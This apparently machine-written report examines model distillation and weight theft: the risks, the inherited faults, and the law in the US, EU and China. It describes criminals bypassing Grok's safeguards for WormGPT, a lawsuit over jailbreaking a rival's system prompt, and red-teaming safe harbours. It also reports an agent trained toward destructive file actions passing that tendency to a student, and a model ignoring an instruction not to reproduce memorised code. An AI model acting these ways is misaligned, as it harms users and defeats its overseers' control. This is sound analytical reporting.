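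Criminals did not need either leaked model to build their own chatbots. The seller of WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals that appeared in 2023, said it used GPT-J, which its developers had published openly in 2021. In 2025, the security company Cato Networks traced two newer versions, one to xAI's Grok, whose rules the sellers had bypassed, and the other to Mixtral, an open-weight model.

Attackers also use the original models. Anthropic's September report describes Russian spies and extortion gangs who used Claude to break into organisations and steal their data. One extortionist worked for about three weeks with a stolen API key. Anthropic can at least detect such people and close their accounts, but nobody can recall a model once it has been published.

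These cases are a poor guide to the danger from newer models. LLaMA could not have found and combined unknown flaws in a browser, so the modest harm from its leak is weak evidence of how much harm a stolen copy of Mythos Preview could do.

### Inherited faults

A copy can also hurt people when everyone involved has an ordinary commercial purpose. If a lender's formula penalises residents of district D more than their repayment record warrants, a rival who copies the formula penalises them just as much. The rival could find and correct the mistake if it had its own repayment records, but it copied the formula to avoid collecting them.

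If other companies use stolen copies of a biased model, the people it treats unfairly have fewer alternatives. Suppose each of three lenders wrongly refuses 30 per cent of creditworthy applicants from a minority. If the lenders make their mistakes independently, only 2.7 per cent of these applicants (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) cannot borrow from any of them. If two of the lenders use exact copies of the third's model, all three refuse the same 30 per cent. Even if an auditor persuades the original lender to fix its model, the copies keep the fault, and their users may not know where it came from.

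Someone copying a model might try to remove its faults by deleting every biased or harmful answer before training the copy. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) found that this can fail. The researchers instructed a language model to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a second model on the lists. The second model named the owl as its favourite animal 12 per cent of the time before this training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards, though the lists contained only numbers. Harmful tendencies spread in the same way, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

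This worked only when both models had started from the same weights or nearly the same ones, and a little algebra suggests why. The instruction to love owls left the teacher's weights alone, but the algebra is simpler for a teacher that got its fondness for owls from a small change to the starting weights. Call that change $\Delta_T$. For a given prompt, let $J$ be the matrix that describes how the model's output shifts when its weights change slightly. The teacher's output then differs from the original model's by about $J\Delta_T$. If the student takes one small training step to reduce its squared error on that output, its weights change by

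$$\Delta_S=\eta J^{\top}J\,\Delta_T,$$

where $\eta$ is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. To see whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction, multiply the two changes together:

$$\Delta_T\cdot\Delta_S=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2\ge 0.$$

The result is never negative, whatever the prompt was about, so learning to predict the teacher's numbers moves the student towards the teacher in general, or at worst leaves it where it was. A student that starts from different weights has a different $J$, so the two matrices no longer combine into a square and the result can be negative.

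The companies accused of distilling Claude do not have the weights from which Anthropic trained it, so they probably cannot use this hidden channel. Someone who copies a commercial service built on an open-weight model can use it by starting from the same model, which is a natural choice because it makes the copy more faithful.

A student model can also pick up faults from its teacher's visible behavior. Dang, Xie and Younis gave an AI agent a strong tendency to take destructive actions on computer files, then trained a student on records of its work. The student picked up the tendency even though they had removed every dangerous keyword from the records, according to Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*. Filtering out keywords still leaves a record of which actions the agent chose and in what order.

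Two models can share a fault without one having got it from the other. Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did so to reach the right answer. Irregular has also seen closed models draw on remembered code. GLM-5.3 could have learned the habit from an American teacher model, but each model could also have developed it separately, because developers train them all on much of the same public code and reward them for correct answers.

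## Is copying a model against the law?

Taking a model's file without the owner's permission is illegal in most countries, whatever the motive. Training another model on answers the owner sells, known as distillation, is much harder to fit under any existing law. The copier is more likely to have broken the law in getting the answers, for example by using a stolen access key, than in training on them. Most of the debate concerns American law because the companies complaining of distillation are mostly American.

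### Trade secrets and the stolen file

US federal law defines a trade secret as information that is valuable because others don't know it and can't readily find it out, and that its holder takes reasonable measures to keep secret. The holder can sue anyone who acquires it by improper means, which include theft, bribery and misrepresentation. In Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, the litigator Sarah Tishler writes that the weights of leading models "comfortably satisfy" this definition. Someone who breaks into the owner's systems to copy the weights therefore steals a trade secret, and also commits a computer crime.

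The best-known prosecution is that of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer who uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to a personal account in 2022 and 2023 while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. Ding's lawyers argued that documents open to thousands of Google employees could not be secrets. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco rejected that defence and convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage, which carry up to 15 years in prison each, and seven of trade secret theft, which carry up to 10 each. The documents described Google's chips and the software that coordinates them rather than a model's weights, but the same statute covers both.

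The law is less clear about people who download weights after somebody else has leaked them. Trade-secret law covers anyone who acquires a secret with reason to know that it was stolen, but information stops being secret once enough people have it. In 2004, a California appeal court refused to bar publication of a DVD-decrypting program for roughly that reason. After LLaMA leaked, Meta relied on copyright instead when it asked the code-sharing site GitHub to remove a program that downloaded the weights.

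### Is there a secret in the answers?

A copier who trains on a model's answers never sees the weights, so the owner has to identify some other secret that the copier took. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) thinks the answers will rarely qualify as secrets, since anyone with an account can get them.

The owner also has to show that the copier obtained the secret by improper means, and US law doesn't count reverse engineering as improper. A company may buy a rival's product, take it apart and use what it learns. *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?* traces the principle to *Kewanee Oil*, a 1974 case in which the Supreme Court called reverse engineering a fair and honest way to discover a secret. Someone who distills a model can argue that querying it is reverse engineering too, applied to a service.

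A model owner's best precedent is *Compulife v. Newman*. Compulife ran a website that gave free life insurance quotes from its private database. A competitor used a program to collect more than 43 million quotes in four days. In 2020, a federal appeals court held that although each quote was public, taking so many could still be improper, because "a robot can collect more quotes than any human practicably could". The court compared the mass collection to photographing a secret from the air. It sent the case back to the trial judge, who found for Compulife, and in 2024 the appeals court upheld the trade secret finding.

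Anthropic counted 1.6 million exchanges a day from Alibaba, which is comparable in scale to the nearly 11 million quotes a day that Compulife's competitor collected, because each exchange is much longer than an insurance quote. Tishler thinks a court could easily apply the reasoning in *Compulife* to distillation. Sokhansanj disagrees because the secret in *Compulife* was a database. Each quote came from that database, so a large enough collection of quotes was a copy of part of the secret, whereas a collection of Claude's answers, however large, is not a copy of any part of its weights.

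A second difference is that Compulife offered its quotes to people filling in a web form, whereas an API exists so that programs can send queries automatically, and the owner sells those queries in bulk. It is hard to call volume alone improper when the owner charges by volume. The owner would have to rely more on the false identities, since the statute lists misrepresentation as an improper means. But it would still be unclear what secret the false identities were used to obtain.

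Under one theory that Tishler quotes, the secret is everything the model has learned, which the owner makes available only through controlled access. The student model does acquire some of this, but the law allows a company to take apart a rival's engine and acquire some of what the rival learned in designing it.

Owners have a better claim to what they deliberately hide. Sokhansanj accepts that the case would be different if distillers got a model's full private reasoning, but wrote in July 2026 that there was no evidence of this. By then, OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of manipulating its API to expose reasoning. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic alleged that distillers were extracting reasoning traces from Claude. These are the owners' allegations, but an owner that proved them in court would have shown that a distiller used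 a trick to obtain a secret.

A similar question arose in February 2025, when OpenEvidence, which makes an AI model for doctors, sued its rival Pathway. It accused Pathway of using a doctor's credentials to gain access and then prompting the model to reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions that guide its answers. Patently-O expected the case to test whether this counts as lawful reverse engineering (*OpenEvidence v. Pathway*, 2025). But Sokhansanj mentions a jailbreaking suit, apparently this one, that settled before the court reached the merits.

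The method of copying matters too. Someone who sends three queries to the lender with the two-fact formula can work out the lender's actual weights, whereas no one who distills Claude gets Claude's weights. The lender would probably still lose in court, because using three ordinary queries and some algebra is a clear case of reverse engineering. A court might also find that numbers so easy to work out were "readily ascertainable" and therefore never a trade secret.

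Owners can forbid reverse engineering in their terms, as OpenAI does. The Rutgers Institute for Information Policy and Law treats it as an open question whether such a clause makes otherwise lawful reverse engineering an improper means of acquiring a trade secret. If it does, any company could remove the exception for reverse engineering its own products by adding the clause to its terms.

Tishler found no published decision directly on distillation. In June 2026, Tishler still called its legality "not clear", according to Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*. Other litigators are more confident. Ng argues in Kobre & Kim's *Michael Ng featured in IAM Magazine on AI Distillation* (2026) that owners are "not powerless" under existing trade secret law, even when their models' answers are widely accessible. Both lawyers work in a field that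 would gain clients from such suits.

### Europe and China

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 also protects reverse engineering by allowing anyone to observe, study or test a product that is on the market or lawfully in their possession. Recital 16 makes an exception where a contract forbids this, though national law may limit such contracts. A clause like OpenAI's may therefore have more legal force in Europe than in the United States. The directive also prohibits acquiring secrets by conduct "contrary to honest commercial practices", which could well include using fake accounts.

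European model owners still have to show that what was copied was secret. *You wouldn't steal a car or clone Claude* examines distillation under British and EU law and calls it "a bit of a stretch" to treat a model's answers as confidential when thousands of users can get them.

Chinese courts have protected a model under unfair-competition law. Douyin, the company behind the Chinese version of TikTok, had trained a model that turned a person's picture into a comic-book drawing. Its competitor Yiruike then offered a similar effect. The Beijing Intellectual Property Court found in 2025 that the two models had essentially the same structure and parameters, and that Yiruike had competed unfairly by using the results of Douyin's work. The court relied on the general clause of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, so Douyin didn't have to prove that its weights were a trade secret or a copyrighted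 work.

*Douyin v. Yiruike* was in effect a case about taking a file. Douyin's proof relied on matching parameters, so it would not have worked against a distilled model, whose parameters would differ from its teacher's.

A newer Chinese rule comes closer to covering the conduct American companies complain about. Since October 2025, the Anti-Unfair Competition Law has prohibited businesses from using fraud or bypassing technical controls to obtain data that another business lawfully holds. It is unclear whether a model's answers count as such data. If they do, an American developer could in principle sue in a Chinese court over fake accounts.

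### Copyright

Copyright protects what a human author expresses. The code that runs a model qualifies, so a thief who takes the code along with the weights infringes copyright in the code. It is less clear that copyright covers the weights, because a training program calculated them. An owner could argue that its staff made creative choices about the data and the training. But those choices affect the billions of numbers in the weights only indirectly, and no engineer could trace a given number to a particular choice.

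A model's owner would also struggle to claim copyright in its answers. In 2025, a federal appeals court in Washington confirmed that a work needs a human author to be copyrighted, and upheld the refusal to register a picture whose only named author was a machine. A customer who contributes enough to an answer might be its author, but the model's owner would not be. The Beijing Internet Court reasoned similarly in 2023, when it gave copyright in an AI-generated picture to the man who had written the prompts and not to the model's developer. OpenAI's terms also assign the customer any rights the company has in an answer.

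Copyright also doesn't prevent people from studying how a product works. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* compares distillation to two cases about video games. Accolade took apart Sega's game code to make games for Sega's console, and Connectix did the same with Sony's software to make a program that ran PlayStation games on a computer. Both companies copied protected code in the process, which a distiller doesn't do. The courts allowed the copying because the companies wanted to learn how the code functioned.

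Sokhansanj thinks it would be a mistake to extend copyright to machine-written answers, because developers would then control text they did not write and how their customers use it. Sokhansanj also considers patents a poor fit, since one model can behave like another without using the other's patented method.

### Breaking the terms

The owner's most direct claim is breach of contract, because the customer accepted terms that forbid training a competing model and then trained one. Monash Lens calls contract law "the real battleground".

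Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley argued in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that such clauses are much weaker than they look. A licence normally gives permission to use something the licensor owns. If nobody owns copyright in the weights or the answers, it is unclear what the developer is licensing. They noted that users constantly broke these terms, yet no developer had sued for damages or an injunction to enforce them.

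The legal obstacle is pre-emption, the rule that federal copyright law overrides state-law claims, including breach of contract, that amount to copyright claims under another name. In 2022, a federal appeals court in New York applied this rule against Genius, a website that publishes song lyrics, which had accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius didn't own the copyright in the lyrics, and the court ruled that it couldn't use its terms to claim equivalent rights. A model's owner who sues over copied answers is in much the same position.

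An older case, *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), favours the owner. Matthew Zeidenberg bought telephone listings on CD and resold them online. Copyright did not protect the listings, but the licence in the box forbade commercial use, and another appeals court enforced it. The court reasoned that a contract is not equivalent to copyright because it binds only the people who accept it, while copyright binds everyone. Courts in different parts of the United States still disagree, so the result of a distillation suit could depend on where the owner files it.

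Henderson and Lemley expect clauses against competition to fare worse than clauses against harmful use, and think they should, because private terms would otherwise let a few companies decide who may build rival models and who may do research. They acknowledge that this leaves developers with fewer ways to stop misuse, but would rather have legislators decide which uses of AI to prohibit.

The licence in *ProCD* survived because a contract binds only the parties to it, but that limit also makes it hard for owners to sue over some of the recent campaigns. SenseTime bought transcripts and needed no account to do so. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Xiaomi used accounts run by resellers, and perhaps only the resellers accepted Anthropic's terms. The owner could sue the reseller for breach or the buyer for inducing it, but would have to find both first.

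### Fake accounts and stolen keys

The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorisation. Until 2021, owners could argue that a customer did the latter by breaking the terms of service. The Supreme Court largely ended that argument in *Van Buren v. United States*. Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. The court held that he had not violated the act because he was entitled to use the database, even though he did so for an improper reason.

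On this reading, a company that opens an account in its own name, pays for it and trains a competitor on the answers has broken a contract but hasn't hacked anything. Someone who uses a stolen API key is at the opposite extreme, because the owner never gave that person access. Sokhansanj cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld convictions of people who entered others' credentials on a public state website to get protected records. Paying with stolen cards is fraud under other laws, whatever the buyer does with the answers.

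Most of the 24,000 accounts that Anthropic reported in February probably fall between these cases. Somebody opened them under false names, and Anthropic then gave them access. A defendant would argue that this access was authorized, and Anthropic would reply that it had barred companies in China and had revoked access each time it shut an account. In 2016 an appeals court accepted a similar argument against Power Ventures, which had switched network addresses to keep collecting data from Facebook after Facebook told it to stop and blocked it. That ruling came before *Van Buren*, but a ban on a named company restricts access, and *Van Buren* left such restrictions in place. Sokhansanj considers this the most promising route for owners.

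A company whose model is copied would not recover much money by suing under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The company can sue if it has lost at least $5,000 in a year, but the act counts only the cost of investigating and repairing the damage and any income lost because the service was interrupted. Sales lost to a rival's cheaper model do not count. Criminal charges are possible, but the United States has no extradition treaty with China.

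### What a court could order

Trade secret law offers model owners the largest damages. A court can award the owner's losses and the copier's gains, and can triple the total if the theft was wilful and malicious. Suppose a company would have paid experts $1 million for solutions to train on, but instead bought 4 billion tokens of a rival's answers at $10 per million tokens, or $40,000. If a court measured the gain by the cost avoided, it could award $960,000, or $2.88 million after tripling. Even with the company's other costs in the case, these sums are small compared with the cost of developing a leading model.

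A court could award far more if it measured the copier's gain by its profits, but then the owner would have to prove how much of the product came from the copying. Outsiders have not been able to measure that share for any Chinese model. A court, unlike outsiders, can order a defendant to hand over its training records, though the defendant may not obey. Tishler expects defendants to say that they used the answers only to check their own model. Checking and training both involve sending many structured queries and saving the answers, so the owner's log would look the same in either case.

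American courts can award damages for sales in other countries when part of the wrongdoing happened in the United States. In 2020, a jury awarded Motorola about $765 million against Hytera, a Chinese radio maker whose engineers had brought documents and source code with them from Motorola. The judge later reduced the sum, but in 2024 an appeals court agreed that the law could apply to Hytera's foreign sales. That case involved stolen files, which made it easier to show how much the product depended on the theft.

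Keeping a copied model out of the country would be difficult. The US International Trade Commission can ban imports made with stolen trade secrets, but in 2015 a federal appeals court held that its power covers only physical articles, not digital data. That case involved digital models of teeth sent over the internet. The commission could therefore block a robot containing a stolen machine-learning model, but not a download of the model. The EU directive lets courts forbid the sale or import of goods that benefit significantly from a stolen secret, and order their destruction. No court seems to have applied this to a downloaded model.

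American regulators have made companies delete models, though for reasons other than copying. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete face recognition models it had trained on customers' pictures without proper consent. A court could also order a distiller to delete its model. If the distiller has already published the weights, the order would cover the distiller's own copy and perhaps websites in the court's jurisdiction, but not the copies people have downloaded.

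The law may also affect people who build on a copied model. Thinking Machines, for instance, trained on data from Moonshot's Kimi. Someone who uses a stolen secret is liable if they knew or had reason to know where it came from, but Tishler thinks it is far from obvious how that rule applies to weights anyone can download. Three American agencies publicly accused Moonshot in September 2026, so a company that starts using Kimi now will find it harder to claim that it had no reason to ask where the model came from. The accusation is not proof, though, and the rule applies only if distillation takes a trade secret.

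### Government measures by late 2026

So far the owners have made their accusations mostly in blog posts, memos and letters to legislators, perhaps because their legal claims are weak and a lawsuit would open their own training methods to inspection. They have had more success with the US government, although it has done more to describe the problem than to punish anyone.

| 2026 | Measure | Main content | Stage |
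|---|---|---|---|
| April | White House memorandum NSTM-4 | Sharing information with developers, advice on defences, a promise to explore penalties | Administration policy |
| April | Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Public list of attackers, a vote on export restrictions, optional sanctions | Approved in committee, 43–0; still a bill in July |
| October | AI Cyber Defense Act | Voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks | Newly announced bill |
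| November | Joint report of two House committees | Calls for imposing costs on illicit extraction | Recommendation |

The White House memorandum imposes no penalties. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes it as groundwork and points out that developers hesitate to warn one another about fraudulent accounts because they fear breaking antitrust law. Its author belongs to an institute that has asked the government for guidance on this.

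The harshest measure available without new legislation is the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to supply with controlled technology. Zhou reported in mid-October that the department had not listed any company over distillation. Zhipu has been on the list for other reasons since January 2025 but still carried out its campaign against Claude in the summer of 2026, so listing the other companies might punish them without stopping their distillation.

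The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) is the most ambitious of the bills. As introduced, it defines a "model extraction attack" as unauthorised querying of a model to build or improve another, if the copier gets round access controls, uses false credentials, or breaks terms that forbid training on the model's answers. Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) supports legislation but objects that the definition relies too heavily on terms of service. The model's owner writes those terms, so it could turn a breach of contract into grounds for sanctions by changing them.

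The bill's definition mentions only querying a model, so despite its name, the bill does not cover taking a model's file. It also applies only to foreigners. A French company that broke Anthropic's terms by training on Claude's answers would count as an "entity of concern", even though France is not on the bill's list of hostile countries. xAI would not count, despite Musk's admission, because it is an American company.

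The bill's timetable is also odd. The government would have up to 180 days to identify the attackers. Within 210 days it would have to vote on adding companies to the Entity List, but only for attacks made after the first assessment was finished. The first vote might therefore cover only a month of attacks and none of the campaigns of 2025 and 2026. The president could impose sanctions for those earlier campaigns but would not have to. Just Security defends this discretion because it leaves room to bargain with the companies or with Beijing. The committee amended the bill before approving it, according to the bill tracker The Lobby (*Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026), so some details may have changed.

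The more modest October bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary guidance, after first defining a distillation attack and distinguishing it from ordinary sharing among developers. In *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, Johnson (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Pat Harrigan, believes rivals can stay six to twelve months behind American companies for 5 to 10 per cent of the spending. That implies a ten- to twentyfold saving, well above Epoch AI's estimate for computing power alone.

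In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a joint report that compares Chinese models to Huawei's telecoms equipment. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later had to pay $5 billion to replace it. The committees found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely. Severe sanctions would therefore hurt American businesses too. Just Security warns that a full block on dealings with a Chinese developer would raise hard questions for American firms that have built products on its models.

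In September, the United States accused Chinese AI firms of maliciously copying AI technology. Reuters' *US accuses Chinese AI firms of ‘malicious’ copying of AI technology* (2026) noted that the accusation could complicate a planned meeting between the two countries' leaders. Ten days after the accusation, Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reported that China had warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain its AI models. These might include restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, which the House committees say Beijing has reportedly considered.

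### Developers who trained on other people's work

The developers who want their models' answers protected trained those models on books and websites, mostly without asking permission. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI Hit With Copyright Suit from Writers* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the journalist John Carreyrou and other writers sued Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Perplexity for using pirated books, which their complaint calls a "deliberate act of theft". Anthropic had already agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle another suit over pirated books, or about $3,000 for each of some 500,000 works, according to AI Law Wiki. The settlement required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files but let it keep its models.

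Chinese critics make the same charge. AFP's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026) reported the government's version in July. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at SenseTime. He accuses Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" it had climbed. Anthropic has since accused SenseTime as well.

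Some evidence suggests that developers took more from writers than distillers take from developers. Tishler's firm describes an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4o and two other models to expand plot summaries into full text. The models then reproduced up to 85–90 per cent of some copyrighted books that were not in this extra training data, so they must have stored the text earlier. A distilled model, by contrast, contains none of its teacher's weights.

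Developers can reply that a chatbot does not replace the books it learned from, while a model distilled from Claude competes directly with Claude. The difference is real, but the argument is risky for developers because writers complain that machine-written books compete with theirs. In June 2025 the judge in *Kadrey v. Meta* wrote that such competition could make training unlawful in many cases, although the writers before him had not proved it. The writers' case against developers gets stronger if learning from someone's work is wrong when it produces a competitor, but if learning is allowed as long as the result doesn't reproduce protected text, developers have a good defence against writers and distillers have one against developers.

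A better reply is that the distillers lied to get the answers. But the judge in Anthropic's earlier case made the same distinction against Anthropic. He held that training on books the company had bought was fair use, but that downloading pirated copies to build a library was not. Sokhansanj would treat distillation in much the same way, by pursuing false identities and ban evasion while leaving developers free to learn from one another. Under that approach, Anthropic pays for the pirated books and the distillers are liable for the fake accounts, but a competitor who openly bought Anthropic's answers would owe only what a court would award for breach of contract.

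## What legal protection does an auditor have?

If an auditor suspects that a hiring website ranks women below equally qualified men, they might test it without the company's invitation by creating fake job-seeker accounts, sending thousands of queries and training a copy of the site's ranking model on the answers. The site's terms probably forbid all of this. In the United States, no general law protects the work. The auditor depends on courts reading anti-hacking and anti-piracy laws narrowly, on prosecutors choosing not to bring charges, and sometimes on a company's promise not to sue. The European Union gives some researchers a right to data, but only from very large online services.

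### Opening test accounts

The most relevant American ruling is *Sandvig v. Barr*, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia decided in March 2020. Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, computer scientists at Northeastern University, planned to post fictitious jobs on sites such as LinkedIn and Monster, create fictitious candidates, and see whether race or gender affected the rankings. They would label the profiles as fake so that real employers and job seekers didn't waste time on them. The plan would still break the sites' terms, and the Justice Department would not rule out treating that as a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The researchers therefore sued before starting the study.

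Judge John Bates held that breaking a consumer website's terms is not a crime under the act. The terms are long and companies can change them at will, so criminal liability based on them would turn each website "into its own criminal jurisdiction". A user commits the crime only by bypassing an authentication gate, such as a password that checks whether they are the person entitled to enter. An auditor who logs in as an invented job seeker, using that account's own password, doesn't bypass the gate, because the site gives an account to anyone who signs up.

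The auditor is less safe if the site requires proof of identity. Wilson had once used borrowed business details to get into CareerBuilder, and the judge declined to say whether that was legal because the researchers had promised not to do it again. An auditor who wants access to an API sold only to verified businesses could face the same question. The judge also left open whether an auditor who continues after a cease-and-desist letter commits a crime, and noted that breaking a site's terms might still lead to a civil suit.

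The judge found that the research was legal and dismissed the case as moot. The ACLU of D.C.'s *Sandvig v. Barr*, a page by the researchers' lawyers, calls the ruling a victory but "just one judge's opinion". The Supreme Court's narrow reading of the act in *Van Buren* a year later supports the ruling. In 2022, the Justice Department told prosecutors that creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites is not enough to justify federal charges. That policy does not bind the companies, and a later administration could withdraw it.

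Auditors take a greater legal risk when they invent loan applicants than when they invent job seekers. It is a federal crime to knowingly make a false statement to an insured bank to influence its decision on a loan, and the statute has no exception for research. Groups that send testers to banks usually have them ask about loans and leave before they apply, but an auditor who wants the model's decisions on hundreds of invented borrowers has to submit applications for them.

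### Sending the queries

Automated queries can raise a problem under copyright law. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical locks that control access to copyrighted works, and an AI service runs on copyrighted software. A researcher who gets around an account ban might be accused of breaking such a lock. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions from this rule on the advice of the Copyright Office.

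IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Section 1201 NPRM Includes Petitions for New Exemptions* (2023) describes a petition by Jonathan Weiss for an exemption that would let researchers bypass access controls on generative AI platforms to study bias, and share their methods. The request later expanded to cover "trustworthiness" research, including research on sexually explicit and copyright-infringing outputs. NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that the Copyright Office must consult, supported allowing such research.

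The Copyright Office refused the exemption in October 2024. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, its head, Shira Perlmutter, found that the researchers' difficulties "arise from third-party control of online platforms" and not from section 1201. A company can close a researcher's account regardless of copyright law, and an exemption would not reopen it. Suzy Wilson of the Office says in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) that the refusal was not a judgement on the policy behind the research.

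The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* calls the reasoning "actually good news", because the Office also made clear that common AI research techniques do not by themselves violate section 1201. Courts don't have to agree with the Office, but companies have also had trouble using the section against automated collection. In July 2026, Techdirt reported that a judge had dismissed Google's section 1201 suit against SerpApi, which automatically collects Google's search results. Google may file again.

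The next round of exemptions is under way, with public comments on ten proposed classes scheduled until March 2027 and renewed exemptions running from October 2027 (U.S. Copyright Office, *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026) lists captioning, smart TVs, video games and repair among the classes. It doesn't mention AI research, but the list is incomplete, so it is unclear whether anyone has proposed that exemption again. The Office also intends to renew the existing exemption for good-faith security research, which covers finding security flaws, not bias. By the Office's reasoning, a new exemption would not help an auditor much, because the main obstacle is the company's control of the account.

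Companies have used that control. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were using data from volunteers' browsers to study its political advertising. Facebook said they had broken its rules on collecting data.

A company can also sue for breach of contract, although it may struggle to show a loss. X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had breached X's terms by collecting posts and had published reports on hate speech. X claimed tens of millions of dollars, saying that advertisers had left as a result. In 2024, a federal judge in California dismissed the suit, finding that X wanted to punish the group for what it had published, and X appealed.

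If an auditor's copy stays private, it takes no customers from the owner, so the owner's main loss is to its reputation, the kind of loss X tried to recover. The owner could still ask a court to order the auditor to stop, and defending against even a weak claim is expensive for a university laboratory or a small newsroom.

### Promises not to sue

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asks AI companies to promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith and report problems responsibly (a legal safe harbour), and not to suspend their accounts for doing so (a technical safe harbour). It suggests that an independent body such as a university could vet applicants to help companies tell researchers from abusers. It also suggests that suspended researchers should have a proper appeal.

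Midjourney, an image-generator company, had repeatedly suspended the accounts of the artist Reid Southen, one of the paper's contributors, after he showed that its generator could produce near-copies of film stills.

More than 350 people signed a letter supporting the proposal. After seeing an early draft, OpenAI extended its protection for security researchers to "academic model safety research". Cohere, a Canadian developer, said it allowed adversarial testing of its API but made no explicit legal promise. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting software flaws, published standard wording that companies can adopt to authorise good-faith research on their AI systems.

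None of this clearly covers extraction. A tester who gets a chatbot to give a dangerous answer can report the problem and stop, but an auditor who extracts a model has a copy that a competitor would want. An auditor who extracted an OpenAI model would have to argue that the general promise overrides the specific ban on extraction in OpenAI's services agreement.

An auditor is safer asking for permission first. Carlini and colleagues got OpenAI's approval before they extracted the last layer of its models, checked the result with the company and then deleted the data. They were looking for a technical weakness that OpenAI had reason to fix. An auditor who asks permission to look for discrimination may be refused, and will have warned the company that an audit is coming. Safe harbours offered by AI developers do not protect an auditor from a bank or a recruitment firm that has made no such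 promise.

### What European law adds

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act goes further by requiring companies to hand over data. It applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers apply to a national regulator, which checks that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and can keep the data secure. The researchers must study "systemic risks" in the EU, which include discrimination, and make their results free to read. The detailed rules took effect in October 2025.

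The company has 15 days to ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken the service's security, and it must propose another way to provide the data. A less demanding rule covers data that anyone can see on the platform. Researchers at non-profit bodies can qualify under that rule without a university post.

These rights can override a company's terms. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. For example, X's terms forbade eligible researchers to collect the data automatically.

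The AI Act gives authorities stronger powers but mostly leaves out independent auditors. For high-risk systems, such as those that score loan applicants or rank job candidates, supervisors can see the documentation and the training data. They can demand the source code only if these are not enough to check compliance. A national equality body can ask for the documentation and, if that is not enough, have the supervisor organise a test of the system. The rules for these systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in late 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, in some cases until December 2027.

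| Route | Who qualifies | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, vetted access | Researchers at research organisations, approved by a regulator | Internal data from very large platforms and search engines |
| Digital Services Act, public data | Independent researchers, including those at non-profit bodies | Data already visible on the service |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Supervisory authorities | Documentation, training data and, as a last resort, source code |
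| AI Act, high-risk systems | Equality bodies and similar authorities | Documentation, and a test of the system if needed |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | The Commission's AI Office and experts it appoints | The model's answers through an API, or deeper access including source code |
| Trade Secrets Directive | Journalists and people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest | No access, but a defence if the owner sues |

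An independent auditor can sometimes collect a model's answers from the people affected by them. Ajarra and Basu point to Article 86 of the AI Act, which entitles someone refused a loan on the basis of a high-risk system's output to an explanation. A consumer group could gather these explanations from volunteers without opening false accounts, though it would be limited to real applicants and could not vary one detail at a time.

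The last row of the table matters most to an auditor who has already made a copy. Under Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive, courts must reject a trade-secret claim against someone who was exercising freedom of expression, or who acted in the general public interest to reveal "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity". If an audit finds no discrimination, there is nothing to reveal, but the directive's preamble lets courts protect people who had every reason to believe in good faith that they met the conditions. The defence applies only to trade-secret claims, so the owner can still sue for breach of contract.

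American trade-secret law offers a narrower protection. An individual can disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. An auditor could therefore give a copy of a model to a civil rights agency. This protection would not cover publishing the model or breaking into a computer to obtain it.

### New York's compulsory audits

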